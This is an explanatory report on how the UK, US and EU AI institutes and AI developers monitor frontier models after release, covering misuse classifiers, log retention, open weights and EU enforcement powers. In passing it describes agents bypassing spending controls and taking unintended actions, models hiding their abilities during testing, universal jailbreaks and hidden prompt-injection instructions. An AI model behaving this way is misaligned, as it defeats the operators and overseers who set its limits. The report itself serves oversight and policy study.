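# What government AI institutes can monitor after frontier models are released

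## What are these institutes, and what is there to monitor after a model is released?

An AI institute is a government body that tests or supervises advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Governments began to set up these institutes in late 2023, and the best known have focused on examining models before release. Monitoring a model after release is different because by then other companies have built it into their products, people use it for purposes that nobody listed beforehand, and most records of what it does are on private servers.

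### The institutes

The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The institute's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its remit narrowed when it was renamed. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new criminal misuse team would do research jointly with the Home Office. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director (Beaumont, 2025).

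No law requires developers, the companies that train models and offer them to others, to give UK AISI access to their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress how much this access depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days.

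The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). President Trump later ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the effects of that change inside NASA. By October 2026 the centre was called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST web page that sets out its mandate. Its agreements with developers and its published assessments still use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

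CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for what its mandate calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries and is charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover assessment both before and after release. In the autumn CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's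 findings.

The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Only the AI Office may enforce those rules (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Act leaves most products built on these models to national authorities. For example, if a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model unfairly rejects applicants, the case belongs to a market surveillance authority in one of the 27 member states. Every state was due to name its contact point by August 2025, but the Commission's list had only eight in March 2026.

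UK AISI and CAISI are therefore evaluators, which rely on what they can measure themselves and what developers agree to tell them. The AI Office is a regulator and can demand documents and impose fines. American state laws that require developers to report dangerous events send those reports to state agencies rather than to CAISI. In October 2026 the British government was still considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

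Institutes in other countries are usually evaluators. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, South Korea opened one in November 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Singapore has the Singapore AI Safety Institute, France has the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and Canada has the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, whose initials are also CAISI. All six countries belong to a network that started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The other members are Kenya, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. India announced an institute in January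 2025 but is not on the membership list in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network's new name describes its work fairly well. Its first guidance document, which members completed around their 2026 meeting in Seoul, is about testing. It covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results between evaluators, and draw out a model's full abilities. The Singaporean institute came closest to studying how models behave after release, with a paper on how to test a whole product in realistic conditions instead of the model alone.

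### How a model reaches its users

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three roles in getting a model to its users. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers and answers requests, and the application developer builds the product people use. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, or different companies can fill them.

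Sometimes one company develops a model and another hosts it or offers it to users. A developer can sell access through a programming interface, which lets another firm's software send requests to the model and show the answers under its own brand. The language-learning company Duolingo built Duolingo Max on OpenAI's GPT-4 this way, and its customers have no dealings with OpenAI. A developer can also let a cloud company host the model. The French firm Mistral did this with Mistral Large, which Microsoft offered on its Azure servers. Businesses that use the model through Azure send their requests to Microsoft.

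The last route is to download the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai did so with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI later assessed the model. Many people who use open weights run them on servers rented from a cloud company, which then acts as the host. Others run the model on their own machines, without any company as an intermediary.

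A developer's own staff may use a model for months before its release, or use one that the company never releases. During this internal use, there are no customers who might notice a fault and complain. The model can still affect outsiders if it has access to the internet.

### Why testing beforehand cannot replace monitoring

Other industries routinely monitor their products after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, continues to track a medicine's effects across the population, and can add a warning to the label or take the product off the market. The US standards agency NIST supports doing the same for AI. Its March 2026 report, based partly on three CAISI workshops, calls monitoring deployed AI systems "a crucial practice" because the systems vary and behave unpredictably.

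Part of the difficulty is that evaluators have to guess how people will use a model. They can give it school exam questions, but Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue in *Safe beyond sale* that such tests reveal little about harm to society, and that some situations, such as two AI systems interacting, cannot be predicted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating deliberate abuse as immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. Most organisations do not draw up a systematic list of the ways someone might abuse their system.

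Tools can also expand what a model can do after its evaluation, even if the model itself has not changed. A model that only produces text can draft a fraudulent email. With a web browser and an email account, the same model may be able to find the victims' addresses, write to each of them and answer their replies.

A model often changes after release. Developers update it and adjust the filters around it, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can train it further, including to stop it refusing harmful requests. Even on the day of release, the public version may differ from the one evaluators saw. Developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is a sensible way to measure dangerous abilities but gives evaluators little idea of how well the public version's safeguards will hold up. A model might also hide its abilities during testing, and UK AISI has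 been experimenting with ways to detect this.

Widespread use also exposes failures that are too rare for testing to catch reliably. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million requests. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that handles 100 million requests a day will give that answer about a hundred times a day.

Testing before release is still useful, because monitoring usually reveals a problem only after someone has run into it. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's refusals on almost any subject. The institute helped fix weaknesses of this kind.

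### Incidents, near misses and misuse

Officials use the term "AI incident" in different senses. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the standards agency NIST, uses a broad one that covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, uses a much narrower one. It describes a "control incident", in which an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. For example, if an office asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent bypasses a spending control and pays one of them, that is a control incident whether or not the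 office loses money.

A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, the same agent fills in the payment form, but a spending limit at the bank blocks the transfer. Outsiders can't see that anything happened, so they depend almost entirely on the people who were running the system to report it.

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write messages that imitate a bank. The agencies' narrow definition excludes misuse because the model did as its user asked. It also excludes cases where an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, since the agencies count those actions as instructed. A government that collected only control incidents would therefore miss most crime committed with AI. But looking only for criminals would have missed the incidents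 of summer 2026, in which agents on ordinary assignments took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, reported these incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed such incidents, as did UK AISI, from its own work.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", and American state laws require reports of a "critical safety incident". Both terms cover less than the everyday word "incident".

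### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide information about a released model into three kinds, each usually held by different people. Phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money, is a convenient test case for what each kind could show.

The first kind is model integration and usage information, which covers which applications contain the model, in which industries and countries, and how heavily they use it. Hosts usually hold this information. If criminals were using the model to produce phishing messages in bulk, these figures might show that a small, unknown mail application had multiplied its requests within a month. An investigator could then examine that application, but the increase alone would not prove misuse, because a sudden rise in newsletters would look the same.

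Application usage information covers activity inside the product, meaning the requests, the answers, the tools the model calls and the accounts the company has flagged for abuse. Application developers receive it, and hosts process it too, although their customers often expect them not to look. The phishing might be obvious here, for example if a user asks for an urgent message in the style of a named bank, with a link, in twenty languages. But a careful criminal can ask for a polite account reminder and add the link later, and the log does not show whether anyone received the message or believed it.

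Impact and incident information covers harm, near misses and slower effects on society. For phishing, it would come from victims, banks and the police, and a government may well have it before the developer does. But it doesn't show what caused the harm, because a convincing fake email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and the email may not contain anything that identifies the model.

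Each kind of information leaves a gap that another could fill, so Stein and colleagues argue for "interconnected" monitoring, which links the kinds to one another and then to a remedy. For example, a bank could send the text of a fraudulent message to a developer, who could search for it in the logs, find the account and close it. When they proposed this in 2024, AI incidents were reported only through voluntary programmes, according to Stein and Dunlop. Laws in Europe and some American states have since made certain reports compulsory. These laws do less to make the first two kinds of information available, and companies still hold most of it. If a fraudster downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the only log of the requests may be on the fraudster's own computer.

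## What can developers see of their models' use, and where are they blind too?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers could read every request and answer, but its staff read very few. Software flags some of the traffic, people review a small part of what it flags, and the developer closes accounts it judges abusive. The quality of this process matters to governments because a developer can tell an institute only about the misuse it has noticed.

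### From a suspicious message to a closed account

Programs called classifiers start sorting text into categories, in this case "acceptable" or "probably harmful", while the user is still waiting for an answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds its classifiers from Claude, giving each one special instructions or extra training to recognise a particular kind of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation.

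When a request is flagged, the software may block it, pass it to a weaker model, or let it through and mark it for later. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists, but accepted the false alarms because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can halt activity that looks unauthorised, and planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

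Having a second large model check everything adds cost and delay, particularly with agents, which may take many steps to finish one task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method tried at the company Reflection AI. A small classifier reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. In a test on cyber misuse, the classifier caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a separate model that read only the text caught 72.7 per cent. With one extra processor to run the classifier, the service's output fell by only 0.6 per cent.

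Since quick checks make mistakes, developers follow them with slower ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which heavier classifiers re-examine flagged conversations after the user has had an answer, and other programs periodically review the accumulated logs. Even a developer with all these layers may find them inadequate. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

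Some misuse is visible only across many messages. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and each one alone is just a request that the model refused. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless in small pieces. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives these examples to explain why, under a rule that took effect in June 2026, the company keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days. Its software can then examine many requests together. Examining whole accounts also helps catch thieves who have stolen a business customer's password, since their use of the account may differ from the owner's.

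People usually get involved only after the software has flagged something. For business customers under the June rule, Anthropic lets a small set of approved reviewers read flagged conversations, and records each time they do so in a log they cannot alter. Investigators can then look for related accounts and try to work out who is behind them. Developers publish some of these findings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compared developers in late 2025 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published misuse reports. Google had published a detailed study of attempts to misuse its Gemini models, and Meta had published nothing comparable about its frontier models. These reports mostly cover cases the developer chose to describe, so an institute can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

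Developers can also study how people use a model without looking for offenders. Anthropic's Economic Index uses millions of anonymised conversations to show which kinds of work people bring to Claude, and Anthropic (2026) had published six editions by July 2026. These totals can show that more people are asking for help with tax returns without identifying any taxpayer. They would probably not reveal a rare crime, because a handful of conversations among millions is too few to stand out. Removing names does not guarantee privacy either. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymised data.

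Reports from people fill some of the gaps. Anthropic has an address where users can report safety problems, pays outside researchers who find weaknesses, and gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. Yan and colleagues (cited by Sidhu and colleagues) studied incidents in generative AI cloud services in 2025 and found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of them. That figure may overstate how well human reporting guards against misuse. Customers have good reason to complain when a service fails, but a fraudster who gets a useful answer won't report it, and the victim may not know that a model was involved.

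The last step is usually a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the same months a year earlier. This increase of more than sixteenfold does not measure growth in misuse, because the 2026 figure covers any breach of the company's terms, including use from countries where it does not offer Claude, and a developer that improves its detection will ban more people even if their behaviour stays the same. Some of the bans were mistakes. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of appeals, compared with about 3 per cent a year earlier.

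Anthropic's figures on child sexual abuse material show how much such counts depend on the detection method. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching a file's digital fingerprint against a list of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not on the list. Its page for the first half of 2025 mentions only the fingerprint method and gives a total of 613 pieces of content.

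### What developers publish about their monitoring

Most developers have published less about these steps. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 companies and recorded which monitoring practices each described. The table shows the number of companies in each group.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for outside reports | 6 | 0 | 5 |
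| Payments for finding weaknesses | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Staff escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs or use downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The bottom row matters because a model's output often turns up outside the developer's own app. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described a way to track it there. NVIDIA, for example, says its models add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, to their output.

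The comparison covers only what companies wrote in one type of document, and their practice may be better or worse. Anthropic's framework received a "no mention" for monitoring users, although its other pages describe banning millions of accounts. The frameworks from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta were vague about monitoring outputs. An official could not tell from these frameworks whether one developer watches its users more closely than another.

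### Why raw logs would swamp an institute

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose users send a model one billion messages a day, and one in ten million is serious misuse. That makes 100 such messages a day. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 95 harmful messages and about one million harmless ones.

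Even error rates this low would produce about a million false flags a day, because nearly all the messages are harmless and 0.1 per cent of those would be flagged. The 95 real cases would be among them, at about one in every 10,500 flags. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reading one day's flags would take more than 83,000 hours, or a day's work for over 10,000 people.

So the developer adds a slower, more careful filter that examines only the flagged messages. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and removes 99.9 per cent of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 1,000 false alarms are left. Reviewing them takes about 90 hours, a day's work for 11 or 12 people, and roughly one flag in 13 is real. The reviewers never see the other 14 or so of the 100 real cases, because the filters have discarded them.

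Real classifiers may do worse. Alfano and colleagues got their 93.1 per cent with a classifier allowed to flag up to 5 per cent of harmless agent sessions. They counted sessions and passages rather than chat messages, so the comparison is rough, but a 5 per cent error rate on a billion harmless messages a day would mean 50 million daily false alarms. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more misuse. The calculation also assumes that the slower filter can recognise the quick one's mistakes. That may be hard when a security consultant testing a client's network with permission types the same request as a criminal hacker.

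In another respect the example is too pessimistic, because it treats every message separately. If 40 of the 100 harmful messages come from one account, investigators who find any of them can look up the rest. This is one reason developers want to keep records for a while.

An institute that received the raw logs would have to build all of this machinery itself to narrow down the billion messages. Sampling would hardly help, because officials who read 10,000 random messages every day could expect to find one serious case in about three years. They would also be reading thousands of strangers' private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

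Access to findings and statistics would be much more useful. The findings are the cases that investigators have confirmed, with enough detail to warn other companies or the police. The statistics would include how many flags each filter raised, how many proved real, and whether the numbers jumped after a new model came out. The institute would also want to know how much the filters miss, which a developer can estimate by sending its own test attacks through them.

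This arrangement is weak because the developer decides what counts as misuse and how sensitive its filters are. A company that looked less hard for misuse would have fewer cases to report and might appear safer than a more careful competitor. An institute could guard against this by running its own test attacks and asking for the underlying records in selected cases, though the developer doesn't always have them.

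### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Many businesses do not want an AI company to hold their data. Banks, hospitals and law firms, for example, have legal duties to protect client information. Developers have therefore offered "zero data retention", under which they process a request, return the answer and keep neither. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automatic systems still check each interaction, but only on its own, and staff cannot read the content afterwards. However, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings, because the law requires it to report such material.

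Anthropic and OpenAI both consider it necessary to compare messages to catch the most serious misuse, and zero retention prevents this. Anthropic therefore withdrew the zero-retention option for its strongest models in June 2026. Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries, and the company partly reversed the change. By November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations could again use Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications, as a temporary measure. Real-time classifiers still apply to that traffic.

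Both companies are now trying to compare messages without storing them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyber-attacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to see the content. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

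In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a similar design that differs in what the developer learns. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives its type and severity and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI does not receive the prompts or answers unless the customer chooses to share them.

These designs should work well against a thief with a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know. They look weaker if the customer is the offender. A front company warned about its own hacking would have no reason to investigate, although OpenAI could still close its account based on the signal. A government institute that wanted the messages behind a severe alert would have to ask the customer, because OpenAI would never have been able to read them.

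### Models that customers reach through another company

A developer can also be unable to see how its model is used when it sells the model through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, except traffic from customers with a temporary exemption, and AWS staff may review what classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It does not share the retained material with the developers.

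The platform a customer uses therefore determines which company holds the data from a request. Under Anthropic's second arrangement with Amazon, called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data itself. The data stay with Amazon if a business uses Bedrock, and with Google if it uses Google's cloud. An offender with one account on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own platform would leave part of the trail in each company's records, and neither company could reconstruct the whole trail alone.

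Developers may see less when people use their models through another company's application. If a shop's chatbot sends all its customers' questions through one business account, the model's developer may see a single, very busy customer. The developer can warn the shop or cut off its access, but it needs the shop's help to find the person who typed a harmful request.

### Misuse spread over several developers' models

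Even perfect records of one model may show only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said the company was increasingly finding offenders who appeared to use several models. One influence operation, probably of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI's February 2026 report of the same name made the same point about a Chinese influence operator.

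Dividing work among models from different developers can make each part look innocent. In a phishing campaign, one model could write a polite account reminder, another could translate it, and another could build a web page with a login form. Each developer would see an ordinary office task. The offender may not be dividing the work to evade detection, since people with honest jobs also use different models for different purposes.

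The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so a fraud that stays below the level of a national threat may fall outside it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members were using the agreement. The institute also found no public sign that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shared incident data with other companies. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to exchange information with a wider range of outside organisations.

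### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model may see nothing of how the model is used. It cannot read the requests people send to their own copies, ban anyone or recall the model. It can recommend a classifier, but users can leave it out.

This would matter less if open-weight models were far behind closed ones. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* put their lag behind the leading closed models at less than a year and found that it had been shrinking (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). If that still holds, people will be able to download a model about as capable as Claude Fable 5 before the middle of 2027. Anthropic thought Fable 5 risky enough to require 30 days of records, but nobody will be able to impose such a rule on a downloaded model running on someone's own computers.

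It is harder to establish how widely people use open-weight models, for the same reason that it is hard to monitor them. Download counts are a poor guide because one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. Crime provides some evidence of use. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders have reason to prefer them, since a company that hosts a closed model may detect and report the images.

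Cloud companies that host open-weight models could supply some of the missing information. A host can count requests and, if its contracts allow it, check them for abuse. It may choose to do less of this than it does for closed models. AWS, for example, keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from this rule.

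## What can each institute legally demand?

Developers and cloud companies hold most of the records of how people use a model, so an institute must either get them voluntarily or have the legal power to demand them. The EU's AI Office has had such powers since 2 August 2026. UK AISI and CAISI have none, although other parts of the British and American governments have some leverage over developers. Even the EU's powers are mainly for investigating whether a company has broken the rules, not for monitoring a model day to day.

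### How an EU investigation would run

Article 88 of the AI Act formally gives the Commission the exclusive powers over general-purpose models that the AI Office uses. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a national authority that cannot make progress on one of its own cases can ask the Commission to use these powers. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up a national AI safety and security institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), but the Commission will still enforce the model rules.

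The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year, and developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, but not to GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025.

Suppose outside researchers find that a released model will help people write malware, although its developer told the AI Office that the model's filters block such requests. The office would probably start with a conversation, which it calls a "technical compliance dialogue". It had been holding these dialogues for a year before its powers began. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if talking is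 not enough. Officials could ask how the developer tested its filters and whether it had noticed the same weakness. Developers have a general duty to cooperate, but the fines for wrong or incomplete answers apply to the next step, a formal request.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act obliges a developer to draw up, along with any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. In the malware case, the Commission could ask for the filter's test results. It could probably also ask how often the filter had flagged malware requests since release, because those figures would help show whether the developer was controlling the risk. A demand for every conversation about programming would be much harder to justify.

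This reasoning is strongest for systemic-risk models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Only developers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, so there is a weaker legal basis for asking about misuse of a smaller model.

If the developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can also test a systemic-risk model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, even if it has not found the developer's answers inadequate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. This access can match or exceed what the developer gives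 its own employees.

Officials could therefore repeat the researchers' attack on the public version, then examine the model without its filters to see how much the filters contributed. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the developer could see the questions and train its model to pass the test.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has exposed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

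In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be both initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to make the changes requested.

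Before the Commission can fine a developer, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, with confidential passages removed. Article 94 gives it further procedural rights, taken from the EU's general law on product surveillance. The developer can then appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A contested case could easily last longer than the model stays on the market.

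None of these steps works well on an open-weight model. The Commission could ask the developer for its documents and tell it to stop distributing the weights, but the Commission could not control copies that people had already downloaded.

### The Scientific Panel's alerts

The EU's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, can help the AI Office spot problems by sending it a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk group.

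*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for the panel's alerts. A majority of the panel must support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask for more information in the meantime.

If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office may refuse, and it must take trade secrets into account. If it agrees, only the expert leading the task and the colleagues assigned to help can see the answers, and only for a limited time.

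Panel members can include evidence from their own research in an alert, so they could raise the malware weakness without the developer's help. They are less likely to discover that a criminal group has been using the model for months, because they have no routine access to the logs. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models and how well people can monitor what models are doing.

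Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules. The Commission opened a complaints channel for them (2026) two days before its powers began. These companies see things the developer may not, such as the answers their customers receive. But they depend on the developer for their product, which may make them reluctant to complain.

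### Can the AI Office watch use continuously?

No article of the Act gives the AI Office continuing access to usage data (records or statistics of what people do with a model). Article 89 comes closest, letting the office take "necessary actions to monitor" whether developers follow the Act and any approved code of practice they have joined, but it does not list any data that developers must supply. To obtain data, the Commission must send a request under Article 91 that states a purpose and a deadline.

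The 2026 implementing regulation refers to "real or near real-time information" that developers share through a programming interface, and it leaves the Commission to decide the method and how long the sharing lasts. The provision probably governs how developers send information and does not create a new right to it, because it is in an article about sending documents to and from the Commission, next to rules on electronic signatures and registered mail.

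The Commission could still try to combine the two. In the malware case, it might argue that it needs daily counts of flagged requests for two months to check that a repaired filter works. The developer might answer that one report at the end would be enough. The Commission would have a reasonable argument if the filter had already failed once, but a much weaker one for demanding a permanent feed from every developer in case a problem appeared, because Article 91 covers only information "necessary" for assessing compliance.

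Developers may also have no records to hand over for customers with zero data retention, and the model articles do not expressly let the Commission order developers to start keeping them.

A second set of powers does allow such an order, but it applies to products. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, made the AI Office responsible for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. ChatGPT falls into this group, but Duolingo Max would not qualify on that ground because OpenAI built its model but not the app.

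For products in this group, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to retain data. If a company does not cooperate, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers also began to apply on 2 August 2026.

These powers look better suited to monitoring than the model powers, but the AI Office has little to enforce with them for now. It can use them only to check compliance with the Act, and the same amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the relevant rules mostly concern banned practices and transparency. The office could plausibly order OpenAI to keep records showing whether ChatGPT tells people they are talking to a machine, but it would struggle to justify an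 order to keep everyone's conversations so that officials could look for hackers.

Confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can do with information more than what it can ask for. A developer cannot withhold a document just because it contains a business secret, but the Commission must keep the secret out of what it publishes or shows to others. If a developer does not identify its secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. User conversations also raise privacy problems, because they often contain personal data about users and the people they mention. Asking for statistics instead of conversations would avoid most of these problems.

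### The United Kingdom

UK AISI cannot demand a document, insist on testing a model or penalise a developer that stops cooperating. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also pointed out that the institute already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that model testing was still voluntary in August, after agents had misbehaved in several security tests, and that the minister had declined to rule out a law but had not promised one.

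The discussion was about testing before release. A law that guaranteed early access could still leave UK AISI with no right to know what happened after release. The law would also have to specify whether developers must submit only the model or also the tools and permissions it has as an agent.

In October the government announced a wider package that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Calls for regulation were still growing later that month, when *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path". Developers cooperate with UK AISI partly because it is not a regulator, so ministers would risk some of that goodwill by seeking a right to information that developers now mostly provide voluntarily.

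Other British regulators can compel answers on narrower subjects. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information about how a company handles personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from services covered by the Online Safety Act. UK AISI cannot use either power, and neither was designed for questions such as whether a model is helping people make weapons.

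### The United States

CAISI also has no power of its own to make developers submit their models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a law that would let the president impose a review on developers and found none that fit well.

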